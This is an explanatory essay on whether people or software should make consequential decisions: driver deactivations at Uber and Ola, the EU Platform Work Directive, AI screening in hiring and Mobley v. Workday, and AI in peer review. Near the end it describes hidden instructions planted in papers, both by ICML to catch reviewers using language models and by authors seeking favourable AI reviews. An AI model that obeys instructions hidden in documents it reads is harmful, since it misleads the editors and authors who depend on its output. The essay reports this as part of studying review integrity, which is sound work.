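A driver who finds all their work through Uber loses their job when Uber closes their account, whereas a business banned from Instagram may lose only some of its customers. Closing or suspending a worker's account is called deactivation, and it can last a few hours or be permanent. The law can give workers the right to have a person review the decision afterwards. It can also forbid software from making the decision, as a recent EU directive does.

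### How software deactivates a worker

Some deactivations begin with software that looks for fraud in trip records. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber suspended drivers when its systems flagged them for taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares, or for accepting trips they did not intend to complete. A passenger may have asked for the longer route, which trip records would not show. Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company with drivers in Britain, used a "fraud probability score". According to EU Law Analysis (2021), Ola's software also imposed financial penalties on drivers for rides it classified as invalid.

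Platforms also deactivate workers whose customer ratings are too low. Suppose a platform requires an average of 4.6 stars, and a driver has 44 five-star ratings and six one-star ratings. The driver's average is 4.52, so six passengers who were angry about the fare could get the driver deactivated.

Identity checks are a third way workers can lose their accounts. The app asks the worker for a selfie and compares it with a stored photograph, which helps stop people renting out their accounts. If a platform checks 100,000 workers a week and the software fails to recognise one genuine face in a thousand, the platform locks out 100 honest people every week. If the software is worse at recognising some groups, the same people may be locked out repeatedly.

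A suspended driver loses income at once but still has bills to pay. A driver who takes €900 a week in fares and rents a car for €250 a week loses €1,800 during a two-week suspension and still owes €500 for the car. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal noted that an accusation of fraud might also affect a driver's taxi licence, and Uber had told one driver that it might notify the police.

Nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Workers can't always tell whether an algorithm made the decision, so the survey is better evidence of wrongful deactivation than of automation. Drivers elsewhere told the organisation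 that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

Four drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam after it accused them of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. Uber said its software only made the first selection. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, explains that the software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and that two members of Uber's risk team then made the decision. Under internal protocols, these employees were to consider other facts before confirming that a driver had committed fraud.

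In March 2021, the lower court accepted this explanation. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that the judge found the decision was not automated because the two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. Uber welcomed the ruling and, in a statement quoted in Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands*, described "manual reviews by our specialist team".

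In April 2023, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers, because it looked at what the two employees had done. It found that Uber had not shown their part to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by the group that brought the case. The employees worked in Kraków and had not contacted these drivers. Uber did not make clear their qualifications or how they had influenced the result. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures of the team speaking to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent.

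The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible. An interview seems a better sign of a human decision than a second signature. Two employees who see the same file can easily make the same mistake, but a driver can tell an interviewer that the road was closed. The court found only that Uber had failed to show what the staff in Kraków did, not that they had done nothing.

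The court also ordered Uber and Ola to explain their automated decisions, and rejected their argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. In Ola's case, three drivers had asked about their fraud scores, their earnings profiles and how the company allocated trips. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the companies had to disclose the factors they considered and roughly how much weight each carried, so that a driver could understand the reasons for a decision.

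Metikoš calls the rulings a partial victory because the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. If a person had really considered a driver's case, the driver could not use the right to learn how an algorithm had influenced that person. The interviewed driver also lost on this point. Austria's data protection authority had read the same GDPR provision more broadly in 2020, and Metikoš prefers that reading.

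The drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the order concerning two of them and made it pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Few drivers could have pursued the company for that long without an organisation's support.

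### A fine for suspensions without any reviewer

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions in which it found no human involvement. The case began with a 2020 complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, says the fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income".

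Uber said it would appeal. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes suspensions for suspected fraud and covers only one year of the 2018 to 2022 period in the case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber also says it abandoned the policies years ago. If so, the fine can still punish the company and deter others, but it came at least four years too late to protect the drivers.

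### Who chose the workers Meta dismissed?

Office workers can have even more trouble finding out who made a decision. Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company in July 2026, claiming it had used AI systems to choose whom to lay off. ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue* (2026) reports that they had received notice but were still working there. They were among about 8,000 people, a tenth of the workforce, whom Meta planned to lay off.

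The lawsuit claims that Meta relied on keystroke and activity data, dashboards showing how much each person used AI, and performance rankings that algorithms helped to produce. All 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, during which employees can't build up these scores. Meta denied the claims and said that decisions about its workforce "were and are made by people, not AI".

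Both sides could be describing the same process. Suppose one engineer completes 120 tasks in a year, while another completes 60 in six months and spends the other six on maternity leave. A ranking by yearly output puts the second far below the first, though they work at the same speed. If a manager then dismisses everyone near the bottom, a person has made the decision, but the measure used by the software has largely determined who loses their job.

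A court could learn more from the managers' records than from either side's description. It could ask how many names the managers removed from the list, whether they knew who had been on leave, and who would have lost their jobs if the scores had counted only the months each person worked. But the employees may not need to prove who decided, because their complaint also refers to disparate impact. Under this American legal doctrine, a seemingly neutral practice can be discriminatory if it harms a protected group more than others and isn't necessary for the job. A biased ranking can have that effect whether a manager or a machine applies it.

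### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, avoids much of the argument about who decided. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other equally harmful decision, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule protects self-employed people as well as employees. It contains none of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, so a platform can't avoid it by citing a contract or the worker's consent.

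Article 10 also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. They must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. At least every two years, a platform must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how its systems affect individual workers. If it finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent more such decisions, which may mean changing or abandoning the system.

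Article 10(5) doesn't require the person who decides to close an account to have the competence and authority that the people overseeing the systems must have. A platform might argue that anyone who clicks "confirm" satisfies the article. A court would probably reject that argument, given how the Amsterdam court treated Uber's risk team, but the drafters could easily have ruled it out.

Article 11 adds rights that apply even when software only supported a decision, which closes the gap that worried Metikoš:

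- The worker can get an explanation of the decision and discuss it with a contact person who has the training and authority for the task.
- For a suspension, a termination or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
- The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or offer compensation if correction is impossible.

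The last two deadlines can conflict. A driver who requests a review ten days after the decision may get the reply on day 24, although the text, read literally, requires the platform to correct the decision by day 14. Article 11 also excludes workers who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation, so some self-employed people may have to rely on that regulation for a review.

Article 7 forbids platforms to identify someone by comparing their biometric data with that of people in a database. It seems to allow comparing a driver's selfie with that driver's own photograph, but if the comparison fails, a person still has to decide whether to suspend the account.

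Member states had to put the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, of the 27 member states, had adopted the necessary laws. About half of the others were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Directives bind governments rather than companies, so a driver in Germany generally can't rely on Article 10 against a platform until Germany puts it into national law. The GDPR still applies there, but it has exceptions, and the meaning of the word "solely" is disputed.

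### Deciding first or reviewing afterwards

Suppose a platform's software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud, and 200 of them are innocent. If the platform suspends an innocent driver and doesn't clear them at once, the driver asks for a review and gets the account back two weeks after the suspension began.

| Arrangement | Innocent drivers suspended | Days of work they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Software suspends, and a person reviews on request | 200 | 2,800 |
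| A person confirms flags first, but clears only three in ten innocent drivers | 140 | 1,960 |
| A person investigates first and clears nine in ten | 20 | 280 |
| Software suspends, and a person investigates every case within a day and clears nine in ten | 200 | 460 |

A careful human decision before an account is closed protects innocent drivers best, but a careful investigation within a day of the closure protects them nearly as well. Both do far better than a reviewer who mostly approves decisions without examining them. Review on request would do much worse if some innocent drivers never asked for it, because they would lose their accounts permanently. A ban on dismissal by machine therefore protects drivers better than a right to a slow review, but only slightly better than a fast review that they don't have to request.

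The ban also means that if each investigation takes a day, the 800 guilty drivers work for one more day. The delay matters little if they have been adding a few euros to fares, but a great deal if a passenger has reported an assault. Platforms can reasonably object that they need to suspend a driver immediately in such a case, and Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies.

However, the Directive doesn't require a full investigation before a suspension. An employee on a night shift can read the passenger's report, suspend the driver within minutes and leave the investigation to colleagues. Reports of violence should be rare enough for a large platform to keep someone on duty around the clock to handle them, though a small delivery company might find this harder. Lawmakers could let software impose a hold of a few hours in defined emergencies, as long as the platform pays drivers for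 the lost time if it later clears them. These payments would also discourage platforms from calling every case an emergency.

The cost of human decisions seems manageable. Suppose a platform with 100,000 drivers considers 5,000 suspensions a month and spends half an hour on each. It would need about 15 full-time staff. At €60,000 a year each, they would cost €9 per driver per year. Some of the most serious decisions would probably take little time. Uber reported 126 deactivations for low ratings, and spending an hour on each would have occupied one employee for about three weeks. Failed identity checks are more numerous, but a worker can often resolve one by taking another photograph.

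The objection that reviewers will approve closures without thinking is more serious, because a directive requiring human review doesn't eliminate automation bias. Uber already had two people confirming each account closure for fraud. Lawmakers could require a conversation with the worker, or at least a chance to reply, before any permanent closure. Regulators can check whether a platform contacted a driver much more easily than whether an employee thought about the file.

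A platform could also leave an account open but offer the driver hardly any trips. Article 10(5) should cover this if it harms the driver as much as a suspension would, but a driver may not be able to tell it from a quiet week. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective action against Uber, includes a claim that the company's automated allocation of trips breaks Article 22.

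### Evidence from the first countries to adopt the law

Researchers could measure the Directive's effect because countries are adopting it at different times. They could compare the same platform in Estonia, which has adopted it, and in neighbouring Latvia, which had not by 1 December. If wrongful suspensions fell from 10 to 6 per 1,000 drivers in Estonia and from 10 to 9 in Latvia over the same period, the law would probably have prevented about 3 per 1,000. This comparison would understate the effect if the platform changed its procedures in both countries at once.

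Independent investigators would have to judge a random sample of suspensions to find out how many were wrongful, as with closed social media accounts. Platforms should also disclose how long cleared drivers waited and how much they earned before the suspension. Researchers would have to count the complaints passengers made about flagged drivers while a person was still deciding their cases to test the safety objection.

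The Directive introduces the ban and the right of review together, so even good results from Estonia wouldn't show which of them was responsible. A platform could separate their effects with an experiment in Britain, where the law generally permits automated decisions with safeguards. For suspected minor fraud, it could randomly choose some drivers whose cases a person would decide before any suspension, and let software suspend the others at once, with a human investigation within a day. If innocent drivers lost about as much work either way, the case for the ban would have to rest on dignity or accountability. If the people deciding first also upheld most of the mistaken flags, platforms would do better to spend the money on interviews and faster reviews.

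## Hiring

Suppose a thousand people apply for a job, software cuts the list to ten, and a manager interviews those ten and hires one. The manager rejected only nine applicants, and the software's rejection was final for the other 990. This process satisfies a rule that a person must decide whom to hire, but such a rule protects very few applicants unless it also covers the earlier steps.

### Where most rejections happen

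Employers usually screen out applicants who lack some requirement, rank the rest, interview those near the top and make an offer. Software already does much of the screening and ranking. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2021 survey of American, British and German executives. Among those whose companies had recruitment software, more than nine in ten used it for filtering or ranking, and 88 per cent agreed that qualified people lose out when their résumés don't closely copy the job description.

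*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes the hiring process for one junior web developer vacancy, which drew 34,493 applicants. The recruitment platform micro1, with which two of the researchers are affiliated, advertised the job and randomly chose 25,536 of the applicants for a process that began with a 30- to 40-minute AI interview.

| Stage | People left | Lost at this stage |
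|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation to the AI interview | 25,536 | |
| Completed it | 6,403 | 19,133 |
| Reached the software's pass mark | 287 | 6,116 |
| Made the recruiters' shortlist | 35 | 252 |
| Passed an interview with the hiring manager | about 19 | about 16 |

The recruiters could have shortlisted anyone, including people who had failed or skipped the AI interview, so formally they made the rejections. In practice they concentrated on the 287, and the table is based on the assumption that all 35 finalists came from that group. If they did, about 99 per cent of applicants dropped out of contention without a person seriously considering them.

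The design of the screening step also affects who gets through. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 600 invented résumé-job pairings. In one procedure, the model judged each pairing once. In the other, an AI agent representing the employer and another representing the candidate exchanged evidence before deciding. GPT-5.5 advanced 33.3 per cent of applications with the single judgement and 39.3 per cent with two agents. Among borderline cases, its rate rose from 4.5 to 26.2 per cent. The two-agent procedure also rejected some applicants whom the single judgement had advanced. An employer can therefore change who reaches a recruiter without changing the model or the job, though a higher pass rate doesn't show better selection.

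### AI interviewers and human recruiters

Employers can also have software collect information and people judge it. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The experiment randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

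Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test score and decided whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73 per cent received an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a human, a relative increase of 12 per cent. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month, so the recruiters don't seem to have made offers to weaker applicants. In a 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of those hired did not decline.

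Nearly half of the company's recruiters wrongly predicted that people interviewed by the AI would be less likely to stay, and only 13 per cent predicted the opposite. The transcripts show that the AI covered more topics and drew out more of the information that recruiters use, which may explain the error. Given the choice, 78 per cent of applicants picked the AI. In the AI interviews, 5 per cent of applicants quit because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7 per cent had technical trouble. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own.

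This is good evidence that a person doesn't have to conduct the interview. It is no evidence that a person has to make the decision afterwards, because software didn't make the offers in any of the three groups. Nor did the experiment test the earlier screening. Before it began, the company's software had already removed online applicants who gave too little detail about themselves. The jobs were also entry-level ones, paying about $280 to $435 a month, and the company wanted everyone who met its standard. A firm with one vacancy can't make more offers, only a better one. (After the study, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company.)

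Aka and colleagues come closer to testing selection for scarce places. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs all completed an AI interview, but only half the recruiters saw the resulting reports. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. The manager passed 46 per cent of those chosen with the reports and 29 per cent of those chosen without. In the web developer experiment, the finalists from the AI process did better by 20 percentage points, but with only 35 finalists in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

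The reports seem to have helped by checking what applicants claimed. About 21 per cent of those who completed the web developer interview listed a required skill on their résumé and then showed no knowledge of it. Even a careful recruiter could not have discovered this from the résumés alone, so requiring a person to read every résumé would not have achieved the same result.

An AI interview transfers much of the work to applicants. The 6,403 people who completed the one for the web developer job spent 35 minutes each, or about 3,700 hours in total, competing for 35 places on a shortlist. It may also drive away people the employer would want. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 job applicants to different kinds of interview. According to Aka and colleagues, requiring a recorded interview for an AI to assess cut the number who continued by about 53 per cent, with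 the largest losses among women and the best qualified. A smooth conversation is also not necessarily a good test. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that an AI interviewer can reward a way of speaking that has nothing to do with the job.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American law on hiring software depends largely on disparate impact, the same doctrine about neutral-looking practices that the Meta employees invoked. Regulators often check for it with the four-fifths rule, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and treating a result below 0.8 as a warning.

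Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The employer would have had to select 40 women to reach it. A low ratio doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to justify the practice. The ratio would also be 0.6 if the employer had selected five of ten men and three of ten women, but with so few applicants, a gap that size often arises by chance.

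The ratio also depends on which step someone measures. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and software advances 100 men and 60 women to a recruiter, who hires one in ten from each group.

| Step | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software advances | 100 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 | 0.6 |
| Recruiter hires | 10 of 100 | 6 of 60 | 1.0 |
| Whole process | 10 of 1,000 | 6 of 1,000 | 0.6 |

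The recruiter has treated men and women equally, so an audit of the recruiter alone would find nothing wrong. But having a person make the final decision hasn't helped the women whom the software rejected. A recruiter could hide the software's bias by hiring ten of the 60 women, but the US Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a discriminatory test earlier in the process.

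Group ratios can't identify which women should have advanced. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes scoring each applicant twice, the second time with sex, race, age and similar information set to the values of the favoured group. If the second score would reverse a rejection, the case goes to the top of a reviewer's list. On American census data, reviewing 5 per cent of the decisions this way found 55 per cent of the people harmed, compared with 6 per cent when the reviewer chose cases by group. The method can only find bias from information the auditor thinks to change, and it was tested on census records rather than job applications. Still, it would give a reviewer much better cases than the ten finalists.

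### Whether models discriminate more than people

In the 1980s, a British medical school wrote a program to sort its applicants, based on whom its staff had admitted in the past. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes how the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff had done so. Returning the decisions to the same staff would not have removed the discrimination.

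Language models learn from far more than one employer's past choices, so researchers test them by changing the names on otherwise similar résumés. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that match résumés to job descriptions and found that they significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of tests. That figure measures how often a gap appeared, not how many people would lose an interview because of it.

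An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five language models score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models gave women higher scores than similar men, and gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

Human discrimination in the United States appears to be about as large. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,000 invented applications to large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different outcomes, but it gives little reason to think that either people or models are free of bias.

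An average can hide how discrimination is spread across employers. Kline and colleagues found that a minority of companies accounted for much of the discrimination, so a Black applicant could do better by applying elsewhere. If many employers use the same biased model, applying elsewhere helps less. But a developer can correct one model much faster than thousands of employers can retrain their staff. The models in these audits are at least a generation old, so an employer should test the one it uses now.

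Having a recruiter make the final decision won't necessarily correct any remaining bias. In one experiment, people followed biased shortlists about 90 per cent of the time.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case is against Workday, which sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company for discrimination in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that some rejections came within hours. Workday denies discriminating. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control and human oversight.

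American discrimination law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and those who act as their agents. In January 2024 the court found that Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. But as the law firm Proskauer explains, that July the court accepted that Workday could be an agent, because employers had allegedly given the company their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. If the court had decided otherwise, applicants might have had to sue hundreds of employers separately, each of which could say it didn't know how the software worked.

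Workday also argued that it doesn't "recommend" anyone, since employers take part in each rejection. One of its tools rates how well an applicant's skills match a job, from "strong" to "low". In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that software can be part of a decision even if it can't reject anyone automatically. The court let people aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim. The ruling is preliminary and based on Mobley's allegations, and it didn't find that the software discriminated. But it means Workday couldn't end the case just by arguing that a recruiter was involved.

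The court has since let most of the case continue. In 2026 it rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July the court refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately. In June it had also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that this law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is also liable.

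In September the plaintiffs asked to represent classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that each employer chooses whether to switch the features on (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

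Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and the nearly 500 that hadn't. A list of rejections therefore proves little. Most applications fail everywhere, and someone with a 3 per cent chance of success each time would have about a one in 20 chance of failing a hundred times in a row. But the comparison doesn't show that the software is fair either. To show that, someone would have to compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at both sets of employers, and the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include ages. Workday has tested its software for bias, but the court ruled in June that lawyer-client confidentiality protects the results.

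### American rules on hiring software

The United States has no federal law requiring a person to take part in hiring, so the rules vary by city and state.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring tools every year. Employers must also publish the selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race, and tell applicants about the tool in advance. They don't have to test for age discrimination, so the law would not have helped with Mobley's age claim. They also don't have to stop using a tool if its impact ratio is 0.6. The law covers only tools that replace human discretion or outweigh everything else the recruiter considers, so an employer can conclude that it is exempt because its recruiters are involved.

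Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The city has rarely found grounds to impose them. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city relied mostly on complaints, which work poorly here because applicants can't see the tool.

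California has two sets of regulations on automated hiring. The first, from its civil rights regulator, took effect in October 2025. It confirms that discrimination law applies to automated hiring tools, makes employers keep records for four years, and lets a court consider whether they tested for bias. Under the second, from its privacy regulator, businesses must, by January 2027, start notifying applicants and letting them opt out of automated decisions, with some exceptions. It applies only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid it by having a person who understands the result, considers other information and has the authority to change the result. A business could therefore be tempted to appoint a token reviewer, as under the GDPR.

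California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. It would have given job applicants only a notice. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a new version, SB 947, in early 2026.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was more ambitious. It would have required yearly impact assessments, reasons for rejections and, where feasible, an appeal to a person. Legislators postponed it until June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments but keeps notices, explanations and a limited right to human review.

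| Rule | Must a person decide? | Notice | Audit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | Yes | Yes, every year | No |
| California's civil rights regulations | No | No | No, but testing can count as evidence | No |
| California's privacy regulations | No | Yes | A risk assessment, not a bias audit | An opt-out, or in some cases an appeal to a person |
| California's SB 7 (vetoed) | Not in hiring | Yes | No | Not for applicants |
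| Colorado's 2024 act (replaced) | No | Yes | A yearly impact assessment | Yes, where feasible |
| Colorado's new law | No | Yes | No | Human review, where commercially reasonable |

Since October 2026, according to Mills, Connecticut's SB 5 has, by contrast, stopped employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. None of these rules requires a person to do the screening. An applicant who wants human review usually has to ask for it after being rejected, and many applicants never learn that software was involved.

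### The employers' case

Employers say they can't read every application they receive. Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to figures the plaintiffs took from a company witness. Applicants can now use AI to write a tailored application in seconds, which increases the number of applications and makes them harder to tell apart. In the first of micro1's experiments, the maximum résumé score was 96.5 for every job, and the finalists whom recruiters chose without the AI reports averaged 92.

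The average workload per organisation is less daunting than the total. Spending one minute on each of those 356 million applications would take about 5.9 million hours. Divided among the more than 11,500 organisations that Workday says use its software, that is about 516 hours each, or a quarter of one employee's year. But a minute isn't enough for a careful review, and applications aren't evenly spread. At that pace, the web developer job alone would have needed 575 hours. Applicants would probably gain little from a recruiter skimming that many résumés in a row.

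Employers can also argue that human screeners are biased and often choose badly. Aka and colleagues cite research in which managers who overrode a job test hired people who left sooner than those the test would have selected. They also cite a study in which a machine-learning screener chose better candidates than human reviewers did and gave more interviews to people with unusual backgrounds. Those applicants might therefore do better when software screens them.

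These arguments justify using software to screen applicants only if people supervise it. An employer that can't read 30,000 applications can still read 300 of the rejected ones. It can also publish the requirements that lead to automatic rejection and have a person check complaints from applicants who say they meet them. A named manager can be responsible for the screening criteria without having met any of the applicants those criteria exclude. A full appeal for every rejected applicant would make less sense, because most of them lost to a better candidate rather than because of an error, and the job may be filled before the appeal is decided.

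### Data on rejected applicants

An employer could estimate how many suitable people its software rejects by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants. It would mix them with applicants the software advanced and not tell the interviewers which were which. Suppose the software rejects 10,000 people, the employer interviews 300 of them, and 15 pass. The software has then probably missed about 500 suitable people, give or take 250. At half an hour each, those 300 interviews would take 150 hours.

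That would measure the software's mistakes, but not whether people make fewer. To compare them, the employer could run the same kind of experiment as a platform testing its appeals, randomly sending applications to software, to human screeners, or to screeners who see the software's ranking. The same interviewers would then judge everyone who got through. The employer should also track how the people it hires perform for a year or more, since an interviewer's opinion is an imperfect guide to how well someone will do the job.

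It would also need to record which applications a recruiter opened, for how long, and what score the recruiter saw first. With applicants' age, sex and race, stored separately from the applications, an auditor could calculate the impact ratio at each step. If older applicants advanced at 0.8 times the rate of younger ones when people screened them and at 0.6 times the rate when software did, the software would probably be widening the gap. If the figures were reversed, requiring human screening would harm the people it was meant to protect.

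## Deciding what gets published

AI has made plausible research papers as easy to write as plausible job applications, so editors now have much the same problem as employers. AI can also do much of a reviewer's work, such as checking whether a proof holds or whether the data support the conclusion. The main disagreement is over whether AI should also choose which sound papers to publish.

### Who chooses the papers

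A journal editor rejects clearly unsuitable papers and sends the rest to specialist reviewers, who criticise them and recommend a decision, but the editor makes the decision. In computer science, where conferences do much of the work of journals, more people take part. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers in 2026. Nearly 18,000 reviewers assessed the papers, 1,728 area chairs weighed the reviews and recommended decisions, and 251 senior area chairs discussed the borderline cases. Four programme chairs then made the final decision on almost all of the papers.

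Four people can't have judged that many papers themselves. They must have approved most of what the area chairs, who had about 14 papers each on average, recommended. As in hiring, a rule that a person makes the final decision would mean little to authors if software did the work leading up to that decision.

### What the rules allow

Several organisations expressly reserve acceptance decisions for people. John Benjamins, an academic publisher, says it uses no AI tools "for the purpose of making decisions on publications". AAAI, which runs one of the largest AI conferences, told its 2026 reviewers that decisions about which papers reached the second round "will be made solely by human reviewers". STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, says that reviews and decisions "remain the responsibility of" its committee members and reviewers. STOC's promise is weaker, because people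 can be responsible for a decision that a machine made.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors and publishers but can't require them to follow its advice. A 2021 version of its website, *Promoting integrity in scholarly research and its publication*, introduced a discussion document on AI in editorial decisions, which deals mainly with accountability, responsibility and transparency. COPE has since commented on generative AI. But *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026), a Scholarly Kitchen guest post in favour of using AI, argues that reviewers still lack clear, practical guidance on what they may do.

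They have to follow the rules of each journal or conference instead, and these vary widely even within one field. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, collected the rules in force at the end of September 2026, including these:

| Journal or conference | What reviewers may do with AI |
|---|---|
| *Contemporary Accounting Research* | Nothing, not even polish a finished report |
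| *Journal of Financial Economics* | Improve their wording and search the literature, but not upload any of the manuscript |
| *Journal of Finance* | Draft or edit reports and look up references, if they check the facts |
| ICML 2026, stricter policy | Nothing |
| ICML 2026, looser policy | Understand the paper and polish a review, but not judge the paper |
| ICLR 2026 (machine learning) | Use AI if they disclose it and answer for the result |

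Even the looser rules usually leave the assessment to the reviewer. ICML's looser policy, for instance, forbids "delegation of judgement and critique of the paper" to a language model. Authors could insist on the stricter policy, and did so for 29 per cent of main-track papers.

Reviewers often ignore such rules. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under ICML's ban admitted using AI anyway, and many of them blamed their workload. Under the looser policy, 36.5 per cent admitted at least one forbidden use, and 41 per cent had used AI to check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention. ICML also caught some offenders by hiding instructions in the papers it sent out, telling any model given the file to put two unusual phrases in the review. It caught 398 reviewers this way and rejected 497 of the reviewers' own papers.

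Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI. A journal that let a model accept papers without human review might publish one because of instructions that no person had seen.

### Trials at conferences

The most cautious use of AI is to comment on the reviews rather than the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, in which an AI system commented on more than 20,000 reviews about an hour after reviewers submitted them. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments, which played no part in decisions on the papers. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27 per cent of the reviewers revised their reviews. The revised versions were about 80 words longer, and evaluators found them more informative. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for language-technology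 conferences, is now testing a similar tool. Its *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* warns that a flagged review isn't necessarily at fault.

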